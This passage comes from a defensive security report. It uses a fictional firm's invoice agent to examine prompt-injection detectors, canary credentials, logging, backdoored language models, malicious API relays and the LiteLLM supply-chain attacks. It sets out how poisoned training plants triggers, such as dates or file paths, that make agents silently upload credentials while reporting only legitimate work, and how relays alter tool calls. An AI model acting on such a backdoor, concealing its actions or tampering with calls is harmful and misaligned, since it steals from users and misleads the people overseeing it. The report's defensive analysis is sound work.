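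Fixed rules produce many false alarms when an agent's normal work resembles an attack. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) applied rules about actions such as sending email and moving money to recorded AgentDojo runs. In banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs. An invoice agent would have much the same problem. Comparing an agent's tool calls with its task misses hidden side effects, because they produce no extra call, and may miss a changed account number in a payment the user requested.

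### What a 1% false-alarm rate means for the invoice agent

Tarnfield's agent makes 12 calls a minute, or 17,280 a day. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless results, it will raise about 173 false alerts a day. A person who spent five minutes on each would need more than 14 hours to review them.

Suppose one result that day is hostile and the detector has an 82% chance of catching it, roughly the best rate on AgentDojo. On average, about one alert in 210 would be real. Tarnfield's staff would probably stop checking alerts long before they reached the real one.

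Tarnfield would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.006% to get down to one false alert a day. Liu's test was too small to establish a rate that low. The smaller version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 raised no false alarms on 1,872 harmless results, but its true rate could still be as high as 0.16%, which would mean 28 false alerts a day.

Published rates also depend on what researchers count as an alarm. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) reports that one defence's false-alarm rate differed by a factor of 7.7 depending on which of its possible verdicts counted as alarms.

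Tarnfield could have people review only the alerts on calls that can do serious harm. If one call in a hundred drafts a payment or sends mail to a new address, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate on those calls would raise fewer than two false alerts a day. Tarnfield could log the other alerts in case an investigation needs them.

### Canary credentials

A canary credential, or honeytoken, is a fake key or password that no legitimate component needs. Its owner plants it where a thief would look and sets up an alert for any attempt to log in with it. Unlike a detector with a 1% false-positive rate, it should almost never raise a false alarm, though a curious employee could set it off.

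*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) describes a way to plant fake credentials without disrupting the agent. The real credentials stay in a store that only the software running the tools can read, and the fake ones go into the text the model receives. Tarnfield could also put a fake cloud key among the files on the platform's machine, where a malicious accounting plugin might find it. A fake login in an old email might expose theft at the mail plugin's vendor, which none of Tarnfield's other checks can detect.

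An alert from a planted credential can trigger a response automatically. In the laboratory set-up of *Optional Traps* (2026), anyone who used the canary key lost access for 15 minutes. But *InferD* (2026) found when its decoys were deployed that planted credentials produce a signal only after someone finds and uses them. A plugin that copies invoices but ignores credentials will therefore not trigger an alert.

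### Logs that must already exist

Tarnfield may first hear about a malicious plugin months after the damage, perhaps from the vendor or a security company. By then it can investigate only what it recorded at the time. MCP doesn't require anyone to log tool calls, as *ChainWatch* (2026) points out, so Tarnfield has to arrange this itself. It needs at least three records, each with the time and the server's address:

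- **Tool descriptions and schemas as served.** The log needs the full text that the platform received, because a hash can prove that the text changed but not recover the wording. The server may have gone offline since, or gone back to supplying harmless text.
- **The arguments of every call.** These establish which invoices, bank details and messages the agent sent to the plugin.
- **The full result of every call.** Without it, Tarnfield can't tell whether the plugin returned a false account number or the model misread a correct one.

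Recording the user's request, the version and hash of each local package, and outbound connections would help explain the other log entries. The logs should be on a separate system, since a local plugin with the platform's privileges could otherwise edit them. *Optional Traps* links each log entry to the previous one with a hash, which exposes inconsistent edits but doesn't prove who wrote an entry.

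Even complete platform logs would not show a copy made on the mail vendor's server. They would list the emails the agent sent or read through the plugin, and Tarnfield would have to treat all of these as stolen. The vendor could also have used its authorisation to read the rest of the invoices mailbox without any tool call from the agent. Tarnfield would need the mail service's own access log to find out whether this had happened.

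## How does a tampered model misbehave, and can the tampering be found?

Tarnfield downloaded its mail classifier from a developer it has never met. The file could contain ordinary malicious software that runs when Tarnfield's server loads it, or there could be a backdoor in the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats these as separate dangers. Malware scanners are the first defence against malicious code, but they can't identify a learned behaviour from the weights.

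### Hostile code in a model file

An attacker can put malware in a model file or its metadata so that loading the model runs the attacker's commands, before the model processes any input. Python's pickle format makes this possible because it can store executable instructions along with the weights, whereas the safetensors format stores only data.

At Tarnfield, the malware would have the permissions of the account that loads the classifier. It could read incoming mail and copy any credentials on that server, much as a malicious local plugin could. Microsoft scans prominent models in its Foundry service for malware. Tarnfield can also run a scanner, prefer data-only formats, and load the file in a confined process without credentials or internet access.

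These precautions don't remove a backdoor from the weights. A backdoored classifier would load normally, pass the malware scan and sort mail correctly until the trigger arrived.

### Training a backdoor into the weights

Fine-tuning gives a model example inputs with the desired outputs, and adjusts the weights to make those outputs more likely. To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds examples in which the input contains the trigger and the output contains the harmful behaviour. The clean examples teach the model to behave normally the rest of the time. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, write the result as a rule with two cases. If o is what the agent observes and t is the trigger, the agent's policy π is:

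- π(o) = the malicious policy, if o contains t
- π(o) = the normal policy, otherwise

*SilentCall* shows how little an attacker has to change. The researchers generated about 9,000 conversations in which an assistant issued commands to do software tasks, and made two copies of each. The clean copy had a system date before 2026. The poisoned copy had a 2026 date and one extra command that uploaded the user's credentials to the attacker's storage. The two copies were otherwise identical, including the assistant's reply to the user.

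They fine-tuned two small Qwen3 models on both sets. The resulting agents issued the upload command on at least 99.6% of requests dated 2026 and on at most 0.6% of earlier ones. At normal settings, their replies never mentioned the upload, while an untouched model with the same upload in its conversation history mentioned it more than 90% of the time. The agents learned this silence from example replies that described only the legitimate work, even though the researchers had not rewarded it. An agent's own summary is therefore poor evidence of what it did.

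Someone other than a model's publisher can tamper with it by poisoning training examples that a company buys or downloads. Boisvert and colleagues found a less direct route. Developers often record a strong "teacher" agent working through tasks and then train a cheaper agent on the recordings. An attacker who controls a web page or tool that the teacher uses can place a prompt injection there, and if the teacher obeys it, the recording becomes a training example. In a tool-use test, the same injection succeeded against the cheaper agent 17% of the time before this training and 100% after.

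Screening the training data did not help much. Boisvert and colleagues ran four safety models over directly poisoned tool-use data. The best of them caught 7.8% of the malicious examples but also flagged 51.8% of the clean ones, mainly because they contained addresses and card numbers. One of the four did much better on web recordings that contained injections, catching 69.3% with no false alarms. It still missed about 370 poisoned examples, and 225 had been enough to give a backdoor some effect.

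### What can be a trigger

A trigger can be almost anything a model can recognise in its input. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) used place names, a range of network addresses, a change of language and formal writing. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research in which the trigger was a set of short strings spread over a conversation. In another case it was fine-tuning, so a customer's own training would switch the backdoor on.

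A backdoor's trigger can be something the attacker has to plant or something that already occurs on the target's systems. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models from scratch on web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands. One trigger was a row of ten unusual punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the name "anthropic", which would come from the target's own computers.

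The harmful behaviour was a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's address, so the attacker can change the script at any time without touching the model again. In the largest model (4 billion parameters), the file path trigger produced the command on 92.7% of prompts and the punctuation trigger on 10.5%. A prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command, so the rate for a single attempt would be lower. The file path trigger worked equally well on paths that were not in the poisoned documents.

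Models also learn natural-looking triggers more easily. When Boisvert and colleagues poisoned 5% of a web agent's training data, a trigger made of ordinary accessibility text worked 98.2% of the time, compared with 8.4% for a random-looking string of the same length.

Someone who wanted to defraud Tarnfield would probably choose a trigger phrase that fits in an invoice, such as an odd payment reference. The classifier would then file a forged invoice as genuine if the email contained that phrase. An attacker who wanted to harm every user of the model at once could use a date as the trigger.

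### What tool access adds

A backdoored chatbot gives the user a wrong answer, which the user may question before acting on it, but a backdoored agent can take a harmful action itself. *Kerkoporta* (2026) explains that the harmful output can be a well-formed tool call, with a valid tool name and valid arguments, which the platform executes as it would a harmless one. Huang and colleagues planted backdoors that transferred money, changed a password, deleted files or emailed an outsider. The backdoors worked almost every time the trigger appeared and never without it.

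In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) built an agent that used its memory tool to fetch stored information about the user, then sent it out in what looked like a search query. The attacker's server could also return search results that steered the conversation, letting it collect more with each turn.

A malicious call is hard to spot among legitimate ones. In 95% to 97% of the cases where the backdoor in *SilentCall* fired, the agent issued the user's requested call alongside the malicious upload, so the user still got the work they had asked for.

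Tarnfield's classifier has no tools, so the worst it can do directly is choose the wrong label. The main model sends mail and drafts payments, so a backdoor there could do far more damage. If Tarnfield replaced its main model with a downloaded fine-tune to save money, it would take a much bigger risk than it does with the classifier.

### How few poisoned examples are enough

Backdoors predate language-model agents, and *You Are the Trigger* traces them to a 2013 neural network experiment. BadAgent (2024) was one of the earliest demonstrations on agents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that its success rates were more than 85% with at most 500 malicious examples. But those examples made up half of the fine-tuning data in BadAgent's main experiments, so it remained unclear whether a larger clean dataset would weaken the attack.

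In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The poisoned documents were meant to make a model write gibberish when it encountered a trigger. With 250 of them, the attack worked at every size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest, the poison was 0.00016% of the training text. In fine-tuning, too, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success.

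Later experiments on agents also found thresholds:

| Experiment | Harmful behaviour | Too few | Enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Writing gibberish | 100 documents | 250 documents |
| Boisvert and colleagues | Leaking customer data through a tool | 40 examples (0% success) | 100 examples (97% success) |
| *SilentCall* | Uploading credentials | Fewer than 750 examples | About 1,000 examples, in most runs |

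The thresholds for the two agents differ by a factor of about ten. The experiments used different models, triggers and tasks, so neither number is a safe limit for other models. In both cases, an attacker needs hundreds of examples, or perhaps a thousand, which one person can generate with a language model.

*SilentCall* reports 161 training runs that varied the amounts of clean and poisoned data separately. Fewer than 750 poisoned examples never produced a working backdoor, however small the clean set was. Near that threshold, the result depended on chance. Four runs that differed only in their random starting point ended with almost the same training error, yet their attack success ranged from 23% to 99.7%. A developer therefore could not detect the backdoor by watching the training error.

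Clean data made the backdoors less likely to fire on requests without the trigger. This limits the attacker, because a backdoor that fires on ordinary requests is easy to notice. When the poisoned examples did not outnumber the clean ones, 31 of the 36 successful backdoors fired on at most 2% of requests without the trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 when poisoned examples were the majority.

Poisoning the web text used for initial training is harder, but it doesn't require access to fine-tuning data. Hu and colleagues found that the file-path trigger's success rate rose with model size, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7%. Success also depended heavily on how they wrote the poison. On the largest model, sample conversations showing the attack produced a 3.2% success rate, compared with 92.7% for ordinary prose that stated the rule as a fact, for instance in a note about a software change. The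 prose is also harder to filter out. At their lowest dose, 2,500 documents, the rare punctuation trigger still worked on 1.4% of prompts, though that figure comes from a single training run.

### Does later training remove a backdoor?

Fine-tuning a downloaded model on a company's own clean data usually doesn't remove a backdoor. BadAgent's attacks generally still succeeded more than 90% of the time after clean fine-tuning. Boisvert and colleagues trained backdoored agents on thousands of clean examples, and the attacks still worked more than 90% of the time on tool use and 100% of the time on web tasks. They also tried reinforcement learning that rewarded an agent for completing its task. This raised task success from 35.4% to 45.3% but lowered attack success only from 99.7% to 99.6%.

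The likely reason is that the trigger never appeared in this training, so nothing penalised the harmful behaviour. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the success rate with the file-path trigger was 92.0% after the first stage of clean training and 92.7% after the last. But backdoors can fade. Souly and colleagues saw one weaken slowly during long clean training, at a speed that varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

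Huang and colleagues tried a more deliberate method in 115 experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model. Because the defender doesn't know the original trigger, they plant a second backdoor with a trigger they choose. They then train the model to behave normally when that second trigger appears, hoping that this also removes the original backdoor.

Planting the second backdoor alone erased the original about 56% of the time. In some of the other cases, the original trigger survived but set off the defender's harmless behaviour instead. After the unlearning step, the original attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. When the attacker had planted two to four backdoors together, the first step erased only about 36% of them, but the full procedure still cleared 19 of 21.

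These results are much better than those from clean fine-tuning. However, the researchers had trained each backdoor to produce a set phrase in response to its trigger. A real attacker would have no reason to include such a phrase, and the method may depend on it. A company that doesn't know the trigger also can't check whether the treatment worked. Tarnfield would do better to replace a suspect classifier with one it trains itself from a well-known base model.

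### What hashes and signatures establish

A signature on a model file, like one on a plugin, shows if somebody swapped or altered the file after signing, but it doesn't establish that the model was clean when the publisher signed it. The attacker in *SilentCall* is the publisher, so the signature would be valid. An honest publisher would also unknowingly sign a backdoored model if its training text included the documents that Hu and colleagues describe.

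Repackaging a model weakens even the limited guarantee that its signature provides. Third parties often compress a popular model soon after its release so that it runs on cheaper machines, and many users run these copies instead of the original. The original signature doesn't cover the compressed file because its contents are different, and *SilentCall* warns that whoever makes the file could add a backdoor.

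Tarnfield should still check the signature and record the hash of every model file it loads. If someone later reports a backdoor in a particular release, Tarnfield can check the record to see whether it ran that file and on which dates.

### Why random tests miss a rare trigger

Benchmarks measure average behaviour, and a backdoored model behaves normally on average. The larger poisoned models in *SilentCall* scored within 0.6 percentage points of the original on 18 standard benchmarks. Hu and colleagues found a difference of 0.2 points on general tests for their largest models. Fine-tuning on poisoned data can even improve an agent's ordinary work, because most of the data is good, so a company comparing several models might choose the backdoored one because it performed best.

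Running more tests helps less than one might expect. Suppose a fraction p of ordinary inputs contain the trigger, the backdoor fires whenever it does, and the tester recognises the bad output. The probability that n random tests find it is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1 input in 10,000 contains the trigger, 1,000 tests find it with probability 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1000, or about 9.5%. Reaching 95% takes about 3/p tests, where p is the fraction of inputs that contain the trigger. That is about 30,000 tests in this case, and about three million if the trigger appears in 1 input per million. If the backdoor fires only half the time when the trigger is present, the number of tests doubles.

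A rare trigger could still do regular damage. Tarnfield's agent makes 17,280 tool calls a day. If its main model had a backdoor triggered by 1 request in 10,000, the backdoor would fire nearly twice a day, yet 1,000 tests would very likely all have come back clean.

The calculation also assumes that the trigger occurs in ordinary inputs. If the trigger is a nonsense phrase that only the attacker will send, p is practically zero. If it is a future date and every test runs with today's date, p is exactly zero, and running more of these tests would not help.

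### Searching for the trigger

A tester can do much better by varying the inputs deliberately. Suppose that a model has the date trigger described in *SilentCall*, and that a tester in 2025 tries ten requests under each of 20 different years, including 2026. The backdoor fires on nearly every request dated 2026. Ten of the 200 tests have that date, so they would almost certainly find the backdoor, provided that the tester thought to vary the date.

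A trigger is also easier to find if approximate versions of it work. Microsoft found that partial or corrupted triggers often activate a backdoor, and in some models a single token (a word or piece of a word) is enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger could also set off the behaviour. But the models that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned mostly ignored strings that only resembled the trigger.

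Microsoft's scanner uses this looseness together with two other signs of a backdoor. One is that a backdoored model tends to memorise its poisoned examples especially well. The other is a change in how the model processes a prompt that contains the trigger. The model's attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of the input influence the next word, treats the trigger almost separately from everything else. Its output also becomes far more predictable. The scanner works in three steps:

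1. It prompts the model with the special markers from its chat format, which can make the model reproduce fragments of its training data.
2. It picks out suspicious strings from those fragments.
3. It tries the strings as triggers, scores them on the signs of a backdoor, and returns a ranked list.

The scanner needs no advance knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour, and no further training of the model. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner found the backdoor in 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%.

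Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output. It may miss a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, for example, because the code differs each time. The scanner also requires the model's files, so Tarnfield could scan its classifier, if that is a GPT-like language model, but not its main model, which it reaches only through the relay.

A trigger defined by meaning is also hard to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) checked whether memorised text would reveal a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 short texts the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the subject, and it would not have activated the backdoor. This tested only the scanner's first step, but the later steps can only work with what that step finds.

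Another way to search is to raise the model's temperature, which makes its choices more random. In *SilentCall*, backdoored models at a very high temperature issued the malicious command on 2% to 4% of ordinary requests with no trigger, while a clean model trained in the same way never did so in 12,000 trials. At a rate of 2%, about 150 requests would give a 95% chance of seeing the command at least once, compared with 30,000 for the 1-in-10,000 trigger. However, the researchers knew which command to look for and did not test whether someone without that knowledge would recognise it. The method is nearly useless for Tarnfield's classifier, which can misbehave only by giving a wrong label, because any classifier gives many wrong labels at high temperature.

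*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measures how well auditors find planted behaviours. It uses 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or deferring too readily to the user. Asking a model directly does not reveal its behaviour. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools. The most effective tools used other models to write many varied prompts for the suspect model.

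Models that had learned the behaviour from documents about it were easier to audit than models that had learned it from demonstrations, and extra training not to confess made models harder to audit. Poisoning with documents was also more effective in experiments by Hu and colleagues. AuditBench doesn't show whether the backdoors that survive best are also easier to find, because its behaviours are mostly general tendencies, and a backdoor triggered by one phrase gives an auditor much less to notice.

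### Reading the model's internal activity

A defender with access to the weights can also examine the numbers a model computes while it processes an input. In 2024, Anthropic researchers applied simple classifiers called linear probes to these numbers in models with deliberately planted backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the probes separated triggered from normal behaviour with an AUROC above 99%, where 50% is equivalent to guessing. *LLM Forensics* (2026) also obtained near-perfect separation on models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger.

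These results are less useful in practice than they look, because the researchers already had the trigger and could compare inputs with and without it. *LLM Forensics* also found that the internal features that detect a trigger don't necessarily control what the model does next, although suppressing certain other features did stop the behaviour. After Huang and colleagues successfully treated a model, it behaved normally when the original trigger appeared, but traces of the trigger were still visible in its middle layers. An alarm based on those traces would flag a model that no longer does any harm.

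False alarms are worse when the defender has to guess what normal activity looks like. Boisvert and colleagues tested Watch the Weights, a method that identifies how fine-tuning changed a model and flags inputs that strongly activate those changes. It caught every attack but also flagged 97% of harmless tool-use tasks and all harmless web tasks, because the data used to define normal activity did not match the agent's real work.

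*SilentCall* measured how far training had moved each model's weights from the original. The weights of the smaller poisoned model had moved 2.2 times as far as those of a clean model trained by the same recipe, and those of the larger had moved 1.5 times as far. To use this method, a defender has to know the recipe and train a clean model for comparison. A large model repository might do that for popular uploads, but Tarnfield wouldn't.

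Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that methods for translating a model's internal activity into text are proving workable, and that Anthropic, which has one of the largest research groups in this area, already runs monitors based on them. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Lindsey adds that the need is growing because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitoring only their text reveals less.

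### Checking what the model does

A backdoor that acts through tools has to issue a tool call, and the platform can inspect that call without knowing what triggers the backdoor. Hu and colleagues consider inspecting calls more practical than guaranteeing clean training data. They suggest running agents with few permissions and requiring approval for risky actions.

Automatic inspection has given mixed results. The two-stage monitor in *SilentCall* caught every malicious call and wrongly flagged 1.73% of harmless ones, but every malicious call in that test was the same upload command. At that rate, Tarnfield would get about 300 false alerts a day, or about three if it monitored only the riskiest 1% of calls. Boisvert and colleagues put two other safety filters in front of their backdoored tool-use agent, and the attack still succeeded every time. Those filters checked each input and action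 in isolation, and sending a customer's details to a web address can be a normal part of an agent's job.

Tarnfield therefore gets more from fixed limits on the main agent. For example, the list of suppliers' account numbers that guards against a poisoned plugin would also block a payment that a backdoor had redirected.

The classifier makes no tool calls, so Tarnfield has to check its labels instead. It could run a second classifier, built by a different developer on a different base model, and have a person review any email the two label differently. Two unrelated models are unlikely to share a trigger, so a phrase that makes one accept a forged invoice should not affect the other. The reviewer would then see the email even if nobody at Tarnfield knew the trigger.

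## What can a compromised model provider or relay do, and how would customers notice?

Tarnfield's relay and the model provider behind it handle every request the agent makes. An attacker who controls either one can read what the agent sends, change what it receives, answer with a different model or stop answering.

The easiest thing for a compromised provider or relay to do is read the requests it receives. These may contain suppliers' bank details, Tarnfield's standing instructions and any password that someone put in an email. Copying the requests doesn't change the response.

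Changing a response takes more skill, because the tool call should look plausible. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* describes four methods. A relay can replace the whole response or append a second tool call to it. It can also insert a call and rewrite the model's explanation to match. The subtlest method is to generate a new response word by word with the same model, steering it towards the attacker's call while staying close to the original wording. The researchers tried 400 malicious injections on four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode). Without extra safeguards, none of the agents stopped any of the four methods. A list of permitted actions and a review by another language model each helped, but neither fully prevented the attacks.

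A relay can also charge for an expensive model and forward the request to a cheap one. The response normally includes the name of the model that produced it, but the relay can put any name there. If the relay refuses service, Tarnfield's invoice agent stops working, and it also loses access to any fallback model that it reaches through the same relay.

### Why encryption does not help

Tarnfield's encrypted connection ends at the relay, because Tarnfield configured the relay's address as its endpoint. A stricter certificate check would only confirm that Tarnfield had reached the relay it chose.

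A relay may itself buy access through other relays. Crosley (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, gives the example of a developer who buys access from a reseller. The reseller buys from an aggregator, which uses the routing service OpenRouter, which calls the company hosting the model. Each of these companies can read and change the text, but the developer knows only the reseller.

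Tarnfield could detect a changed tool call if the provider cryptographically signed the original. But Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, found that no provider enforces cryptographic integrity between the customer and the model. Tarnfield therefore cannot verify that the tool call it receives is the one the model wrote.

### What 428 relays did

Liu and colleagues also measured how often relays abuse their position. They bought access to 28 paid relays through Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify storefronts, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. Crosley, who worked from the full paper, describes the test. For each relay, the researchers:

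1. opened an account;
2. ran a coding agent through the relay in a sandbox, on tasks that called for shell commands, package installations and file changes;
3. executed every tool call that came back, while monitoring network connections, files and processes;
4. had a separate AI agent classify anything suspicious as harmless, potentially malicious or confirmed malicious.

The researchers counted an injection only if a relay changed a tool call into a command or software package that an attacker controlled. Planted credentials also passed through the relays, and the researchers counted one for AWS, Amazon's cloud service, only if someone later used it.

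One paid relay and eight free ones injected malicious code. Seventeen of the free relays touched a canary credential, and one emptied a cryptocurrency wallet that held less than $50. One free relay injected code only after it had handled 50 requests, and another did so only when the agent was approving its own tool calls and working on a Rust or Go project.

A short trial would miss both. Tarnfield's agent would exceed 50 requests in just over four minutes, but an employee who tried ten requests before signing a contract would see no malicious behavior. The true number of malicious relays could therefore be higher than nine. The study also could not detect a relay that copied prompts but never used the credentials in them.

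These figures do not measure the risk of using relays in general. Crosley notes that most of the sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, that two open-source templates dominated the free relays, and that the study left out enterprise and invitation-only services. The paid sample is too small to show that paying makes a relay safer. One in 28 is 3.6%, compared with 2% of the free relays. None of the paid relays used a canary credential, but the true rate could still be about 10%.

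Two further experiments showed how an honest relay's customers can be exposed. In the first, the researchers leaked one of their own OpenAI keys in forums and chat groups that relay operators use. Other people used it to process 100 million tokens, including those from more than seven sessions of the coding agent Codex. In the second, the researchers set up poorly secured relays as decoys, and strangers began routing other people's traffic through them. The decoys handled about 2 billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 Codex sessions. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was running tool calls without asking for approval, so a decoy could have attacked the session simply by changing a command. A customer who had configured only the first relay could not have known that their traffic later passed through a decoy.

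### How the client-side defences performed

The researchers built their own malicious relay and connected it to four agent frameworks, including Claude Code and Codex. None of the frameworks checked whether a response was genuine. Tool calls changed by the relay almost always arrived in a valid form, though a permission prompt or sandbox might still have stopped them from running.

They then tested two defences that a customer can install without the provider's help. One blocks commands that download from unlisted domains or install unlisted packages. The other scores each tool call for unusual features. Crosley reports these results:

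| Attack | Caught by blocking | Caught by scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Changed command | 100% | 89.0% |
| Changed package name | 100% | 50.0% |
| Change made only under certain conditions | Not measured | 50.9% |
| *False alarms on harmless calls* | *1.0%* | *6.7%* |

The samples were synthetic, and the perfect scores did not hold against an attacker who knew about the defence. The blocking rule failed every time when the malicious file was on a permitted domain, or when a harmless-looking command ran a script already on the machine. Scoring also did much worse when false alarms were limited to 1%, catching 43.5% of changed commands and almost none of the changed package names.

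At a false-alarm rate of 6.7%, Tarnfield would get about 1,160 false alerts a day. Blocking suits it better, but its agent doesn't run shell commands or install packages, so the rule would have to cover payments. Tarnfield can check payment drafts against its separate list of suppliers' account numbers, because a relay can change a draft but not the list.

The study's third measure was a log of requests, responses and relay addresses, which doesn't prevent attacks but helps an investigator work out what passed through a relay. Entries averaged about 1.26 kilobytes, so logging every Tarnfield tool call would take roughly 22 megabytes a day. Tarnfield would also need the provider's copy of a response to prove that the relay had changed it.

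### The two LiteLLM compromises

An honest relay operator can still run malicious software. LiteLLM is an open-source relay that companies install on their own servers, and developers also use it as a Python library. Attackers took over its releases twice in 2026.

On 24 March, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, bypassing the project's normal release process. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the compromise probably began with Trivy, a security scanner that the project ran during builds. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) reports that a group called TeamPCP had published a poisoned version of Trivy five days earlier. Liu and colleagues contradict LiteLLM's account by attributing the attack to dependency confusion, in which a package manager fetches an attacker's package in place of the intended one.

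The malware collected cloud credentials, database passwords, environment variables and keys for logging in to remote machines. It sent them to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own. PyPI quarantined the two versions after about 40 minutes. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package of the whole relay, was unaffected because it installed specific, preset versions of its dependencies.

The LiteLLM compromise did a lot of damage even though it lasted just 40 minutes. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* reports that in August the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains. Some of the malicious code was in the file that runs the relay server, where it could have read or changed traffic. But LiteLLM's account describes stolen credentials and no altered tool calls.

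**October.** The second attack began with a mistake in May. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, who both work at LiteLLM, give the sequence:

1. On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal agent platform. The company soon removed the file but failed to revoke the key.
2. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the platform and found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's account. The token gave full control of every repository, and GitHub did not ask for a second login factor.
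3. The attacker added automated jobs that collected secrets from the repositories, including the tokens of two engineers.
4. The attacker used the owner's token to switch off protections and point the release process at a malicious repository.
5. On 21 October, the attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Approval normally required a device in LiteLLM's office, but the company had relaxed that rule earlier in the week to publish releases faster.

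Zanki (2026), in *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain*, also found that the jobs from step 3 had run in LiteLLM's repository 11 days before the release.

The malicious version, 1.107.0, was on PyPI for 1 hour 44 minutes and in the Docker registry for 2 hours 34 minutes. It ran whenever Python started, even in programs that never used LiteLLM. According to Help Net Security, it searched for cloud and browser logins, the login files of AI coding tools, and the provider keys stored in a LiteLLM relay's database. The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). Within about four and a half hours, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen AWS credentials could access. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

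After the March attack, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process and began signing its Docker images. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that in October its own process built, signed and published the malicious version, so a valid signature did not prove that the release was safe. Help Net Security reports a clue in the Docker image's build records, which named the source as Berri-AI/litellm, with a hyphen that the real repository, BerriAI/litellm, does not have.

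If Tarnfield's relay operator had installed either release, the thief might have taken the operator's model provider key and other secrets on the server. Tarnfield's agent would probably have kept working normally, and Tarnfield might have learned of the theft only if the operator told it.

An outsider may be able to compromise a relay without planting malware. Crosley describes a flaw that let any logged-in user of a LiteLLM relay make it send its provider keys to a server the user chose. The developers fixed the flaw in August 2026, but a relay stays exposed until its operator installs the update.

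### What is known about compromised providers

A model provider can do everything a relay can, and it also controls the model. But the tampering that Liu and colleagues documented happened at relays, and the LiteLLM attacks compromised relay software.

In May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages. According to LiteLLM, one of these was version 2.4.6 of the Python library that customers use to connect to Mistral, a major model provider. The malware ran on customers' machines when a program loaded the library. This does not show that anyone had broken into the servers that run Mistral's models.

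None of these incidents is a documented case of an intruder on a major provider's servers changing customers' tool calls, so that attack remains hypothetical. The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because customers would have great difficulty detecting it. The research on relays offers little help either, since *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, like Xie and colleagues, assumes an honest provider.

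### Testing for a change in the model

Tarnfield can't inspect the provider's servers, but it can test whether the model's behavior has changed. It could write 500 prompts, each with a known correct tool, and run them regularly without executing the resulting calls. For example, a question about what Tarnfield owes on invoice 4471 should produce a call to the accounting plugin.

Suppose the model chose the expected tool 96% of the time when Tarnfield set up the test, and 91% of the time today. That is a fall from 480 correct answers to 455. Models choose their words partly at random, so some variation is normal. A standard test compares the fall with the variation expected by chance:

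z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(2p(1 − p)/n)

p₁ and p₂ are the two scores, p is their average and n is the number of prompts in each run. With p₁ = 0.96, p₂ = 0.91, p = 0.935 and n = 500, z is 0.05 / 0.0156, or about 3.2. If nothing had changed, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about once in 750 comparisons. A daily test with its alarm set at that level would give roughly one false alarm every two years, compared with about 17 a year for an alarm set at z = 2.

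With only 100 prompts, the same two percentages would give a z of 1.4, which chance could easily explain. The prompts should differ from one another, because 50 versions of the same question may all fail together and make the evidence look stronger than it is.

Because both runs use the same prompts, Tarnfield can also count the individual answers that changed. If 30 went from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right, z = (30 − 5) / √(30 + 5), or about 4.2. For these two scores, this version of the test always gives a z between 3.1 and 5.

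So the model's behaviour has almost certainly changed, but the test doesn't show why. A routine update by the provider, a relay switching to a cheaper model, or a plugin vendor editing a tool description could all produce the same result.

### Finding the cause

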